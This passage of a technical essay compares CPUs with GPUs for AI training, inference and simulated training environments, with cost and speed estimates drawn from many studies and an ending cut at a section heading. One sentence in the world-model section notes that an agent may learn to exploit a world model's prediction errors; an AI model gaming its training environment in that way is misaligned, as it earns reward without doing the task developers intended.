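The case for using CPUs in training is stronger for storage than for arithmetic. During training, each parameter typically takes up 12 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient and eight for running averages that the optimiser keeps. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 840 gigabytes before it processes any text, while an Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. Developers normally spread the data over many GPUs, even when one would be fast enough for the arithmetic they plan to do.

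*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole model in the CPU's memory. The CPU sends the GPU one layer's weights at a time, and the GPU discards them after use. While the GPU computes with one layer, the CPU sends the next. In the backward pass the CPU sends the layers again in reverse order, and the GPU returns the gradients so that the CPU can update the weights. With one H200 GPU and 1.5 terabytes of CPU memory, the system trained models of up to 120 billion parameters. Without the overlap between sending and computing, its speed in one test fell from 266 to 183 trillion operations per second.

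The CPU updates the weights because this step needs little arithmetic for each byte it reads. Sending the optimiser's data to the GPU and back would take more time than the GPU would save. But the CPU does only a tiny share of the arithmetic. In one test, each training step covered 162,700 tokens, so the GPU did nearly a million operations per parameter, while the CPU's update took roughly a dozen.

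MegaTrain also doesn't make a GPU faster. Yuan and colleagues checked its accuracy by fine-tuning existing models on about 276,500 mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 33.5% to 89.0% correct, the same as with other training systems. Training from scratch takes far more computation. MegaTrain ran at about 250 trillion operations per second with a 32-billion-parameter model, and training that model from scratch at that speed would take nearly 16 years with the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

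A CPU may be able to replace the GPU in this arrangement for small jobs. MegaTrain trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 30 trillion operations per second on an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU from 2020. Measurements cited by Lin and colleagues imply that an Intel server CPU with a built-in matrix unit can multiply matrices faster than that. The comparison favours the CPU, because multiplying matrices is easier than running a whole training step, but somebody with a good server could probably still fine-tune a modest model without a GPU, if slowly.

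### How many CPUs a frontier run would take

No developer has said how much computation its latest model took, so an estimate has to begin with a guess. This one compares H100 GPUs with Intel server CPUs and assumes the following:

- The run takes 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known run of late 2024 took about 5 × 10²⁵, and two years of growth at 4.5 times a year would multiply that by 20.
- An H100 sustains 40% of its rated speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A CPU sustains 3 × 10¹³, which is within the 4 to 11% of an H100's speed that Lin and colleagues report.
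- With its share of the server, network and building, a GPU costs $40,000 and draws 1,400 watts. A CPU costs $10,000 and draws 500 watts. These prices and power figures are round guesses.
- The hardware lasts four years, so a three-month run bears a sixteenth of the purchase price.

| | H100 GPUs | Server CPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Time on a single chip | 79,000 years | 1.06 million years |
| Chips needed to finish in three months | 320,000 | 4.2 million |
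| Purchase price | $13 billion | $42 billion |
| Hardware cost of the one run | $0.8 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Power | 0.4 gigawatts | 2.1 gigawatts |

On these assumptions, training on CPUs costs about three times as much as training on accelerators and uses nearly five times as much power. A rich company or a government could pay that, but would choose to only if it couldn't buy accelerators. The full range from Lin and colleagues gives between 2.9 million and 8 million CPUs. If the run took only 10²⁶ FLOP, every figure in the table except the power and price of a single chip would fall tenfold.

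The estimate favours CPUs in two ways. It assumes that millions of them could stay synchronised, which would be far harder than synchronising 320,000 GPUs. It also assumes that every CPU has a matrix unit. Lin and colleagues' tests suggest that a CPU without one is about ten times slower, so the run would need about 40 million such CPUs. Old servers would therefore be a poor substitute for new ones. The whole Fugaku supercomputer, running at full speed, would take 79 years to complete the run.

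Real runs can also fall well short of 40%. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that training a French model with 7 billion parameters on about 2.3 trillion tokens took 574,564 H100-hours. That is roughly 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per GPU, or about 5% of the rated speed. CPU runs could fall as far short or further, since developers have done far less work on software for training on CPUs.

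All of this depends on AGI needing a training run as large as today's. The brain-based estimate of 6 × 10²² FLOP for 20 years of experience is only twice what training Fugaku-LLM took. About 250 server CPUs could do that much arithmetic in three months if the learning could run in parallel.

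## Experiments: running models on CPUs and on GPUs

A model trained on accelerators can also run on CPUs. Since 2025, people have run models of up to a trillion parameters on CPUs, either alone or with one or two GPUs, at speeds from 0.1 to 28 tokens per second. Most of that variation is due to how fast each machine could read its memory.

### The roofline model

A chip can perform only so many operations per second and read only so many bytes per second. The roofline model finds which limit applies to a given job:

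speed = the smaller of P and B × I

P is the chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read. If you plot speed against intensity, the line rises until I equals P divided by B, then stays flat at P.

In *Pipeline-Native Transformers*, Poperszky (2026) considers a CPU that can do 1 trillion FLOP/s and read 50 gigabytes per second, so it must do 20 operations per byte to use its full capacity. When it decodes for one user, it does two operations with each 4-bit weight, a multiplication and an addition. Each weight takes up half a byte, so the CPU does four operations per byte. At 50 gigabytes per second, that is 200 billion operations per second, a fifth of its capacity, and it waits for memory the rest of the time. Doubling the bandwidth would double the speed, but faster arithmetic wouldn't help.

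For a single user, you can estimate the highest possible speed by dividing the memory bandwidth by the bytes the model reads for each token. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2026) does this for a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up 38 gigabytes at 4 bits. Apple's M4 Max, an ARM chip whose CPU and GPU cores share one memory, reads 400 gigabytes per second, enough for 10.5 tokens per second. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, enough for 88 tokens per second. Its limit is 8.4 times as high because of its greater bandwidth, and it uses about 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

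Batching uses the idle arithmetic capacity by letting several users share each reading of the same 38 gigabytes. The table extends the calculation to this case. The desktop CPU is Poperszky's. The server CPU has a memory bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second and does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is near the low end of what Lin and colleagues' measurements imply for an Intel chip with a matrix unit. The H100 does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The figures are upper limits on the total tokens per second for all users, and they leave out the store of intermediate results that each conversation needs.

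| Users at once | Desktop CPU | Server CPU | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 10.5 | 88 |
| 10 | 7 | 105 | 880 |
| 100 | 7 | 360 | 7,100 |

The desktop reaches the limit of its arithmetic capacity at about five users, the server at 34 and the H100 at 81. As the number of users rises from one to 100, the H100's lead over the desktop grows from 67-fold to 1,000-fold, and its lead over the server grows from about eight-fold to 20-fold.

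Speculative decoding also lets a single user use some of the spare arithmetic. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks all of them in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) offers a draft model that predicts seven tokens at a time for Kimi K3, a very large Chinese open-weight model. Poperszky's desktop CPU could check about five tokens in one pass before arithmetic became the limit, and an H100 could check about 75, so the method gives CPUs no advantage over GPUs.

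### Measured speeds for one user

*Capacity over TFLOPS* (Yune, Majeed and Balan, 2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on two ordinary machines, with the aim of letting hospitals keep patient records on site. Quantised to 4 bits, the model's file was 16.65 gigabytes. A desktop with a six-core AMD chip took 18 seconds to begin its answer and then wrote 2.36 tokens per second. A mobile workstation with an older six-core Intel chip took 85 seconds to begin and wrote 0.62 tokens per second. At those speeds, writing a 500-token reply would take about three and a half minutes on the desktop and over 13 minutes on the workstation, not counting the initial wait.

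The desktop came close to the roofline limit. It read 16.65 gigabytes 2.36 times a second, or 39 gigabytes per second, not far below the 50 in Poperszky's example. The workstation read only 10, so something besides memory probably slowed it, perhaps its low power limit. Both machines also had a small GPU, but the model was too big for either. The researchers didn't try putting part of the model on the GPU, so although the experiment shows that a cheap CPU can run such a model, it gives little evidence of how a GPU would compare.

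GPUs can fall much further below the roofline. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs, serving one user at a time. The L4, a small data-centre GPU that reads 300 gigabytes per second, ran one of the models at 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows, while the H100 ran the same model at 27% of its own limit. For every token, a CPU has to start about 280 small calculations on the GPU, and the H100 finishes each one so quickly that it has to wait for the next. Recording the whole sequence once and replaying it cut the H100's time per token from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, but made almost no difference on the L4. The H100's bandwidth alone would allow about 4 milliseconds, so most of the lost time must have other causes.

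At 11.8 milliseconds per token, the H100 generates 85 tokens per second. The Intel server that Venieri and colleagues tested reads 409 gigabytes per second, so it could generate at most 27 tokens per second with the same 15.2-gigabyte model. The H100 would then be at least three times as fast, though it has eight times the bandwidth. Banasik (2025), in *Memory Access Characterization of Large Language Models in CPU Environment*, cites an older measurement in which GPUs were four to five times faster and another in which a CPU drew about half the power. Together, these would mean that the CPU uses more than twice as much energy per token, because it runs for so much longer.

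### What matrix units add

*SMEPilot* (Chen and Chen, 2026) measured how much SME, ARM's counterpart to Intel's AMX matrix unit, adds on an ARM chip. Eight ordinary cores reached 1.85 trillion FLOP/s, two SME units reached 2.92 trillion, and all of them together reached 4.27 trillion. But the cores and SME units share one connection to memory, so adding the SME units didn't raise the 247 gigabytes per second that the cores could read alone. The bend in the roofline therefore moved from about 7 operations per byte to about 17. Decoding for one user with 16-bit weights performs only about one operation per byte, so memory bandwidth limits it with or without SME.

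A matrix unit should therefore help a lot with prefill and large batches, but hardly at all with decoding for one person. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern on Intel servers running the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. Intel's matrix unit, AMX, improved performance by 1 to 4% at small batch sizes and by hundreds of percent at large ones.

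*HiNa-MoE* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AMX-equipped Intel Xeon with an Nvidia A6000 GPU on the expert layers of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. The CPU kept up with the GPU at small and moderate batch sizes, but the GPU was faster at larger ones. The study concerned machines whose GPU memory is too small for the whole model, so the GPU has to fetch experts from the CPU's memory before using them. With only a few users, fetching the weights takes longer than running the experts on the CPU. A GPU with enough memory for every expert would avoid this delay.

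### Fewer bits and fewer active parameters

If memory bandwidth is the limit, a CPU gains most from reading less data. Quantising the weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the data read by three quarters and could make decoding four times as fast, if the software is good enough. In Chen's tests on the L4, the 7-billion-parameter model took 62 milliseconds per token at 16 bits. Three programs that quantise the weights to about 4 bits took 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds. The slowest expanded the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, which lost nearly all of the benefit.

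Current x86 CPUs have no circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format in which the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, so they must convert each number before using it. LMSYS's *Cost Effective Deployment of DeepSeek R1 with Intel® Xeon® 6 CPU* (2025), a post by Intel engineers, describes conversion routines that took 60 to 70 clock cycles. The engineers halved this time by skipping some rare special cases, and reached 80 to 90% of the speed they got with 8-bit integers, which the chips support.

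Mixture-of-experts models suit CPUs even better. The Intel engineers ran three large models on a server with two 128-core Xeons and no GPU. The tests used 8-bit integers and a single user, with 1,024 tokens each of input and output.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 19.3 |
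| Llama 70B (trained on R1's output) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 13.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 was slightly faster than a model a tenth of its size because it reads about half as much data per token. People read about 300 words a minute, and 14.7 tokens per second is well above that speed. However, the server was expensive and had unusually fast memory. It read 1,450 gigabytes per second while processing the experts, three and a half times as much as the Intel server in Venieri and colleagues' test. At that rate, reading the 37 gigabytes needed for each token should take 26 milliseconds, but each token took 68, so more than half the time was spent on other things.

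A poor setup can waste nearly all of a server's speed. ServeTheHome, a website that reviews servers, ran R1 at 16 bits on two 192-core AMD chips and got about 1.9 tokens per second. Halving the precision would explain only a factor of two in the difference from Intel's result. *Running the Deepseek-R1 671B Model at FP16 Fidelity Alongside Virtualized Workloads* reports that some runs fell to about 0.1 tokens per second. Each processor in the server has its own memory and reads the other's more slowly. The slowest runs mostly came from setups that weren't configured for this.

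Developers could also design models for CPUs from the start. Poperszky built a mixture-of-experts model in which a layer can use an expert's output from an earlier layer, so that the computer can fetch the next weights while it is calculating. A version with 30.9 billion parameters generated 5.94 tokens per second on a rented Intel server. An ordinary model of similar size generated 4.75 using llama.cpp, the usual program for running models on CPUs. This 25% gain is small, given that the ordinary model has to read all its weights for every token.

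Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token but have to store all of them, which costs less with CPUs. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary server memory at about $3 per gigabyte and the stacked memory on AI accelerators at about $30. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1,400 gigabytes, which would cost about $4,200 in ordinary memory and $42,000 in stacked memory.

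K3 would only just fit in the 1,536 gigabytes of memory in Intel's test server, which would have to read 52 gigabytes for each token. If the server read K3 at the same overall rate as R1, about 540 gigabytes per second, it would write roughly ten tokens per second. vLLM describes eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, or eight AMD MI355X GPUs, as the easiest way to run K3.

CPUs can also have high memory bandwidth. *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025), a study of CPU inference, gives figures of about 500 gigabytes per second for typical server CPUs and up to 7,000 for Microsoft's HBv5 cloud servers, twice the figure for an H100. This compares a whole server with a single chip, but it shows that manufacturers can give general-purpose processors fast memory if customers will pay for it.

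### Splitting a model between a CPU and a GPU

*KTransformers*, a system from Tsinghua University, splits a mixture-of-experts model between a CPU and a small GPU so that each chip handles the work it does best. The GPU holds the parts that every token uses, chiefly attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones. The CPU keeps the experts in its memory and does their calculations. According to ADSL's *KTransformers*, a set of reading-group slides, these experts contain about 654 billion of the 671 billion parameters in DeepSeek's model, so the GPU needs room for only about 17 billion.

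Wang and colleagues built a faster version with two lower-end AMD server processors and one or two RTX 5090 gaming GPUs. It ran R1 at its original 8-bit precision at 21.5 tokens per second and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 at 22.4. With R1 at roughly 4 bits, it reached 28 tokens per second, compared with 22 for KTransformers and 14 for a variant of llama.cpp on the same machine. On two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models at original precision scored within about 1.2 percentage points of their developers' published results, so the speed didn't come from making the models less accurate.

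The GPU adds less to decoding speed than one might expect. The experts' calculations on the CPU take about 60% of the time per token, and Wang and colleagues expect speed to be almost proportional to the CPU's memory bandwidth. Intel's server reached two thirds of the hybrid's speed at 8 bits without a GPU, though the two machines differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

The best division of work between the CPU and GPU changes from moment to moment, because some experts receive many tokens and others only a few. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes a system that either copies an expert's weights to the GPU or runs the expert on the CPU, based on how long each option takes as measured while the model is running.

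### Long inputs and many users

CPUs fall behind when the input is long, because prefill, the stage that processes the input, is limited by arithmetic. Intel's server took 1.9 seconds to read 1,024 tokens of input with R1, or about 540 tokens per second. KTransformers, which uses AMX for this stage, also peaks at a little over 500 tokens per second. According to Wang and colleagues, it needs about 20 seconds to read 8,000 tokens and would need an estimated 100 seconds for 32,000. Inputs of that length are common when an agent reads documents or code.

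Wang and colleagues therefore give long inputs to the GPU. Its memory can't hold all the experts, so the system copies them from the CPU's memory a few at a time and runs the whole input through each one before discarding it. A single RTX 5090 processes up to 1,200 tokens per second this way, and finishes a 32,000-token input in under 30 seconds. For inputs below about 4,000 tokens, the copying takes more time than it saves, so the system leaves prefill to the CPU. One gaming GPU can therefore remove much of the CPU's disadvantage with long inputs.

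The slowdown from serving many people at once is harder to fix. When two people used Wang and colleagues' system at once, each got 16.8 tokens per second instead of 21.5. With six users, each got fewer than six tokens per second, and the total was only 61% higher than with one user. In a small batch, different users' tokens mostly need different experts, so the CPU has to read more weights for each additional user.

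Sharing weights between tokens starts to help much only with very large batches. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so a batch of 56 tokens gives each expert an average of one. An H100 needs about 300 tokens per expert to stay busy with 16-bit weights, or nearly 17,000 tokens at once. A company with many customers can come much closer to that than a hospital or a hobbyist can. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens per second from each GPU, with every user getting 50 per second. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* reports 1,622 per GPU for AMD's chip at the same speed per user.

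### What each token costs

An expensive accelerator can be poor value for one user. Chen compared the H100, at a rental price of $3.50 an hour, with the L4, at $0.30 an hour, using the same 7-billion-parameter model. The costs below are based on the measured times.

| Chip and precision | Users | Milliseconds per token | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4, about 4 bits | 1 | 17.4 | $1.40 |
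| L4, 16 bits | 1 | 62.3 | $5.20 |
| H100, 16 bits | 1 | 11.8 | $11.50 |
| H100, 16 bits | 4 | 3.7 | $3.60 |

Chen puts the L4's cost advantage at about sixfold, although the times and prices give nearly eightfold. Most of the advantage comes from using 4-bit weights on the L4 and 16-bit weights on the H100. With 16-bit weights on both, the L4 is 2.2 times cheaper for a single user, but an H100 serving four users costs less per user than that. The L4 ran out of memory when Chen tried four users at 16 bits. Although the L4 is a GPU, it has less bandwidth than a good server CPU, so the result suggests that a cheap enough CPU could also be competitive when serving a single user.

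Chrapek and colleagues tested CPUs in a setting that favours them. They studied confidential computing, in which the hardware protects a program's data so that even the owner of the data centre can't read it. The protection slowed a single Intel processor by roughly 4 to 10% and an H100 GPU by 4 to 8%. Running the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 cost up to twice as much per token on the H100 as on the Intel chip when the batch was small, but the costs were equal at a batch of 128. Longer inputs also reduced the CPU's advantage. With a batch of four, doubling the input length turned an 86% cost advantage for the CPU into a 10% disadvantage.

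Part of the CPU's advantage came from how clouds rent out hardware. A customer can rent just 32 CPU cores but has to rent a whole H100, which has far more capacity than a model of this size needs. Cheaper GPUs such as the L4 weren't an option, because only Nvidia's most expensive chips supported confidential computing. Intel provided hardware and funding for the study.

Accelerators are much cheaper for serving a large model to many users. SemiAnalysis puts Kimi K3 on B300 GPUs at $0.10 per million tokens. Intel's server running R1, a much smaller model, would cost about $13 per million tokens, or 130 times as much, if it produced 14.7 tokens per second around the clock. This assumes $10,000 per processor including its share of the machine, a life of four years, 500 watts per processor and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The real gap is probably narrower, because SemiAnalysis used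 a coding workload for agents, in which input tokens usually far outnumber output tokens and cost less to process, and because the Intel server could also serve a few people at once. But even if these corrections narrowed the gap by a factor of ten, the accelerators would still be more than ten times cheaper.

### Long reasoning

Slow decoding is much more noticeable when a model reasons at length before it answers. At 14.7 tokens per second, 32,768 tokens of reasoning take 37 minutes on Intel's server. Wang and colleagues' hybrid would need 25 minutes at its short-input speed, and a user who gets 50 tokens per second from a data centre would wait 11 minutes. These times are far shorter than the nine hours calculated earlier for a 200-billion-parameter model on an Intel server. That model used all its parameters for every token, at 16 bits, on a machine with slower memory.

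Decoding also slows down as the reasoning gets longer, because the store of intermediate results grows. Wang and colleagues' system fell from 28 tokens per second to 19 at a length of 128,000 tokens, and KTransformers fell from 22 to about 15. These speeds rule out most long reasoning on a CPU when a person is waiting for the answer, but they matter much less for work that can run unattended, since Intel's server could generate about 2.5 million tokens over a 48-hour weekend.

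## Measurements: the computing cost of simulated environments

The speeds measured so far are for the model alone. An AI that learns by acting also needs an environment that responds to its actions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the actions behind good scores more likely. A robot that learned this way in the real world would damage itself and its surroundings, and could make only one attempt every few seconds. Developers therefore mostly use games, physics models and sandboxes, which are isolated computers where a model can run commands without affecting other systems.

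These environments have traditionally run on CPUs, because their code branches constantly and each step depends on the one before. Many were also written for other purposes, such as entertainment, long before anyone wanted to train an AI in them. If the environment takes up most of the computing, faster chips for the model won't help much, by Amdahl's law.

### OpenAI Five: 500 CPU cores for every GPU

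OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, by playing against itself. In June 2018 OpenAI reported that training used 128,000 CPU cores and 256 GPUs, and that the system played 180 years' worth of games every day. That equals about 66,000 games running at once at normal speed, or about two cores per game. Dota's rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and advancing the game by a thirtieth of a second takes milliseconds, compared with nanoseconds for chess and Go engines.

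In 2018, the CPU cores ran both the game and the agent that was playing it. By April 2019, when the system beat the world champions, the model had grown roughly tenfold to 159 million parameters. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that by then the CPU machines ran only the game, while one pool of GPUs chose the moves in batches of about 60 and another pool, of up to 1,536 GPUs, did the learning.

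The ratio of 500 cores to one GPU also depended on giving the model a list of up to 20,000 numbers, such as each unit's position and health, instead of images of the game. OpenAI estimated that drawing the screen for the model would have taken thousands of GPUs.

### Thousands of robots on one GPU

OpenAI used a similar set-up to teach a simulated robot hand to turn a cube, running 6,144 CPU cores and eight GPUs for 30 hours. Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues at Nvidia (*Isaac Gym*, 2021) repeated the task on a single A100 GPU in about an hour.

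A CPU simulator usually gives each copy of the environment its own thread, so a 64-core chip with two threads per core runs 128 copies at once. Isaac Gym, a GPU simulator, puts thousands of copies into one scene and stops them from touching one another. Every copy has the same parts, so the GPU can do the same calculation for all of them, with separate threads for individual bodies and joints. The steps still run in sequence, but each one updates up to 16,384 simulated robot hands. Earlier GPU simulators lost time sending results to the CPU for scoring and back, whereas Isaac Gym keeps the physics, the scores and the model on the GPU. It reached 700,000 steps per second with Ant, a simple four-legged body, 200,000 with a humanoid and 150,000 with the hand.

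The drop from 30 hours to one overstates the GPU's contribution, because Makoviychuk and colleagues also used a different physics engine. When they gave the model a memory, the time fell only from 17 hours to six. Other comparisons have similar problems. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) reports simulating a fruit fly up to 40 times faster than an older CPU system, but that system also used a different learning algorithm. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) found that 19 of 47 papers naming a GPU simulator of this kind never state how many copies they ran, and a speed is hard to interpret without that number.

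*LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) provides a much cleaner comparison. It covers the same task with the same humanoid robot on an Intel desktop CPU and an RTX 4090, using three versions of the physics engine MuJoCo. The table gives the total steps per second; a dash marks an untested combination.

| Copies at once | CPU | GPU, older code (MJX) | GPU, newer code (MuJoCo Warp) |
|---|---|---|---|
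| 1 | 1,126 | 148 | 402 |
| 8 | 8,296 | – | – |
| 1,024 | – | 10,649 | 185,070 |
| 8,192 | – | 7,574 | 377,642 |

With one robot, the CPU was nearly three times as fast as the better GPU version. With thousands of robots, the GPU did 45 times as many steps as eight copies on the CPU. The CPU has 24 cores and could have run more copies, so the GPU's true lead is smaller, though surely still large.

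The older GPU code barely beat the CPU, and with 8,192 copies it was slower. At every step, it checked all 502 pairs of body parts that might collide, whereas the newer code first rules out the pairs that are far apart. When Al-Hafez and colleagues allowed only the feet to touch the floor, the older code became up to nine times faster and the CPU's speed hardly changed. How well a simulation runs on a GPU therefore depends a lot on how much work programmers have put into adapting it. In an earlier test in MuJoCo's documentation, a 64-core AMD processor ran a simple humanoid at 1.8 million steps per second, and an A100 with the older code ran it at 950,000.

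When a robot uses cameras, the simulator must render images as well as compute the physics. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) compares simulators that render an image for the model at every step, and attributes most of its speed advantage to faster rendering. Training a robot with cameras therefore favours GPUs, even where the physics might run well enough on a CPU.

### Simulations that resist the move

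GPU simulators work best when running many copies of a simple body. MuJoCo's developers recommend the CPU version when the next step of a single simulation is needed as soon as possible, for instance to control a real robot. They note that the CPU version also handles a single large mechanism with many connected joints better.

Contacts are hard to simulate on GPUs because their number keeps changing. GPU code is most efficient when every copy has lists of the same length, so it reserves a fixed amount of space for contacts. In MuJoCo Warp, the results become unreliable if a simulation needs more. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) describes this difficulty in simulating a human body with muscles, where contacts occur all over the body and the joints constrain one another. The older GPU code was poorly suited to this, but the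 newer code handled it. Some features are still missing on GPUs, and *MuJoCoUni* (2026) presents a faster way of running many copies on CPUs for people who need those features. Even in Isaac Gym's successor, which Nvidia describes in *Isaac Lab* (2025), users have to set masses and friction through the CPU.

GPU simulators can also give different results for the same simulation. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rolled a ball down a slope into a stack of 27 cubes, in the laboratory and in seven GPU simulators. They found considerable variation between runs, and between copies within one run, even when everything started in the same position. This makes faults harder to reproduce. It matters less in training, where developers often add random variation on purpose so that the robot can cope with the real world.

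None of these engines helps with a web browser or a compiler. They can simulate ten thousand robots in step because the robots are identical, but ten thousand software projects run different programs, so there is no shared calculation to spread over a GPU's threads.

### Sandboxes for software agents

Laboratories now train agents on large numbers of such projects. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Amazon. The model receives a bug report and a sandbox containing the faulty program. It reads files, runs commands and edits the code over many turns. When it stops, the system copies its changes into a second, clean sandbox, runs the project's tests there and scores the model on the results. The model runs on GPUs, and the sandboxes and tests run on CPUs.

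Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, with up to 11,858 open at once. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports a system that supports more than 10,000 at once, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports a total of over 100,000 across training and testing. Cursor, which makes a code editor, needed hundreds of thousands at once to train its Composer model, and its *Composer 2 technical report* describes a platform built in-house for the same scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives the most detail. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one unit of the company's system handles about 3 million sandboxes a day and some 380,000 at once.

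DeepSeek does this with about 160 servers and 30,000 CPU cores, less than a quarter of the cores OpenAI used for Dota in 2018. Thirteen sandboxes share each core, whereas each Dota game needed two cores. Sandboxes can share a core because each one is idle while the model generates its next action. Yan and colleagues found that sandboxes were idle in this way for 74 to 91% of their lifetime. *LEGO-RL* (2026) also reports that running the agent takes up most of the time in each attempt. Setting up the sandbox and running the tests add little on average, though they are occasionally very slow.

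Memory is harder to share than processor time. An idle sandbox still has to keep its files and running programs, because the model's next command may depend on them. DeepSeek's servers have about 250 terabytes of memory, or roughly 0.7 gigabytes per sandbox at the peak. Huang and colleagues put much of their effort into sharing and reclaiming this memory. Demand is also uneven. Amazon's system created 1.8 sandboxes per second on average during one set of runs, but 132 in a single second when two runs started together. A company therefore needs more CPUs than the average load requires, or its training runs must wait.

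### What one step costs

Suppose that in one step of a coding agent, the model writes for eight seconds and its command then runs for two. These times fit the waiting times at Amazon, whose model uses about 3 billion parameters per token. At 50 tokens per second, the model writes 400 tokens, which takes about 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP. The sandbox has two virtual CPUs, usually the equivalent of one physical core, which can do at most about 10¹¹ operations in two seconds. By this measure, the model does about 20 times as much computing as the environment.

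The costs are much closer together, because the sandbox occupies its server for all ten seconds. Amazon reserves 8 gigabytes of memory for each sandbox, so only 21 fit on one of its smaller servers. Amazon had up to 432 GPUs active. If that peak coincided with the peak of 11,858 sandboxes, there were 27 sandboxes per GPU, counting both the GPUs that did the learning and those that ran the model. The table uses the earlier guesses for prices, power use and lifetime, which put a GPU at $1.28 an hour and a server with two CPUs at $0.67.

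| | Share of the machine | Cost of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1/27 of a GPU | $0.13 |
| Sandbox, reserved as at Amazon | 1/21 of a server | $0.09 |
| Sandbox, packed as at DeepSeek | about 1/2,400 of a server | under $0.01 |

The environment accounts for about 40% of the total in Amazon's arrangement and a few per cent at most in DeepSeek's, even if DeepSeek's larger servers cost several times as much. Most of the difference comes from paying for idle memory, which engineers can reduce without new hardware. The environment's share would also shrink with a bigger model, because the model would need more computing while the tests for a given bug would take just as long. Kimi K3, for example, uses about 35 times as many parameters per token as Amazon's model. But the share would grow if the tests ran for many minutes, as they may when the task is to build a large program or run a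 scientific simulation.

This kind of training therefore requires CPUs, but they needn't be the main expense. A developer without accelerators can run the sandboxes easily but will have trouble computing the model's own steps.

### SERA: training without running the tests

A small team at the Allen Institute for AI found that it could build coding agents without the tests. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes how the team built the agents, called SERA, starting with 32 GPUs and, for a long time, essentially one person on the project. The team trained a smaller model to imitate a larger open-weight model's work on the tasks, rather than using reinforcement learning.

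The usual method is to insert a bug into a program, have the large model fix it, and run tests to confirm that the fix works. Dettmers's team lacked the resources for this. It first replaced the tests with a comparison of text, accepting a fix if about half of its lines matched the expected ones. Then it stopped inserting bugs:

1. The team picks a function in a working program and tells the large model that there is a bug somewhere downstream of it, which is usually false.
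2. The model looks around and finds something to improve, such as a missing check or a misleading comment.
3. It writes a bug report that describes this change.
4. It starts again from the report and the original program, and produces a second change.
5. The team compares the two changes line by line to judge how well they agree.

Producing 7,000 examples took 19 GPU-days. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on them did as well as the large model on the program in question. The baseline version, which beat the best earlier open-source method, costs $500 to run.

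Dettmers says that skipping the tests reduced costs significantly because tests take time and CPU cycles, but he doesn't give a figure. Judging by the table, processor time is fairly cheap. The team probably saved more by not having to build and maintain a system that installs thousands of programs correctly. The method also needs a good model to imitate. A student model can outperform its teacher on a private program that the teacher has never seen, but the developers of the first AGI will have no stronger model to copy, so they will need another way to tell good work from bad, which in programming usually means running the code.

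### Worlds generated by a neural network

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, given the current state and an action. An agent can train on these predictions, as in SuperMimic, a method included in *LocoMuJoCo*. The network first learns from records of the ordinary physics engine. The agent then practises in short sequences generated by the network instead of the engine. Because every step is a pass through a neural network, the training algorithm can also work backwards through the sequence and calculate how each action should have been different.

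Replacing a simulator with a neural-network world model changes the environment from branching code into matrix multiplication, and so moves it from CPUs to accelerators. This doesn't necessarily reduce computing time. In Al-Hafez and colleagues' test, the RTX 4090 simulated about 378,000 robot steps per second with MuJoCo Warp. At its full rated speed, the same chip could run a network of only about 110 million parameters that many times per second. Any larger world model would be slower than the physics engine it replaced, although it might still save computing time overall if the agent needed far fewer steps to learn.

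World models are more useful where nobody can write the simulator. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames per second and that stays consistent for a few minutes, without a programmer having to describe the objects in it. However, prediction errors build up over time, and an agent may learn to exploit them. World models are less useful for software. A language model could predict what a test would print, but running the test usually takes a CPU a few seconds and gives the right answer. Much of the environment will probably stay on CPUs if training for AGI consists largely of software tasks, but most of it could move to accelerators if training consists largely of video and robotics.

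### Re-running evolution

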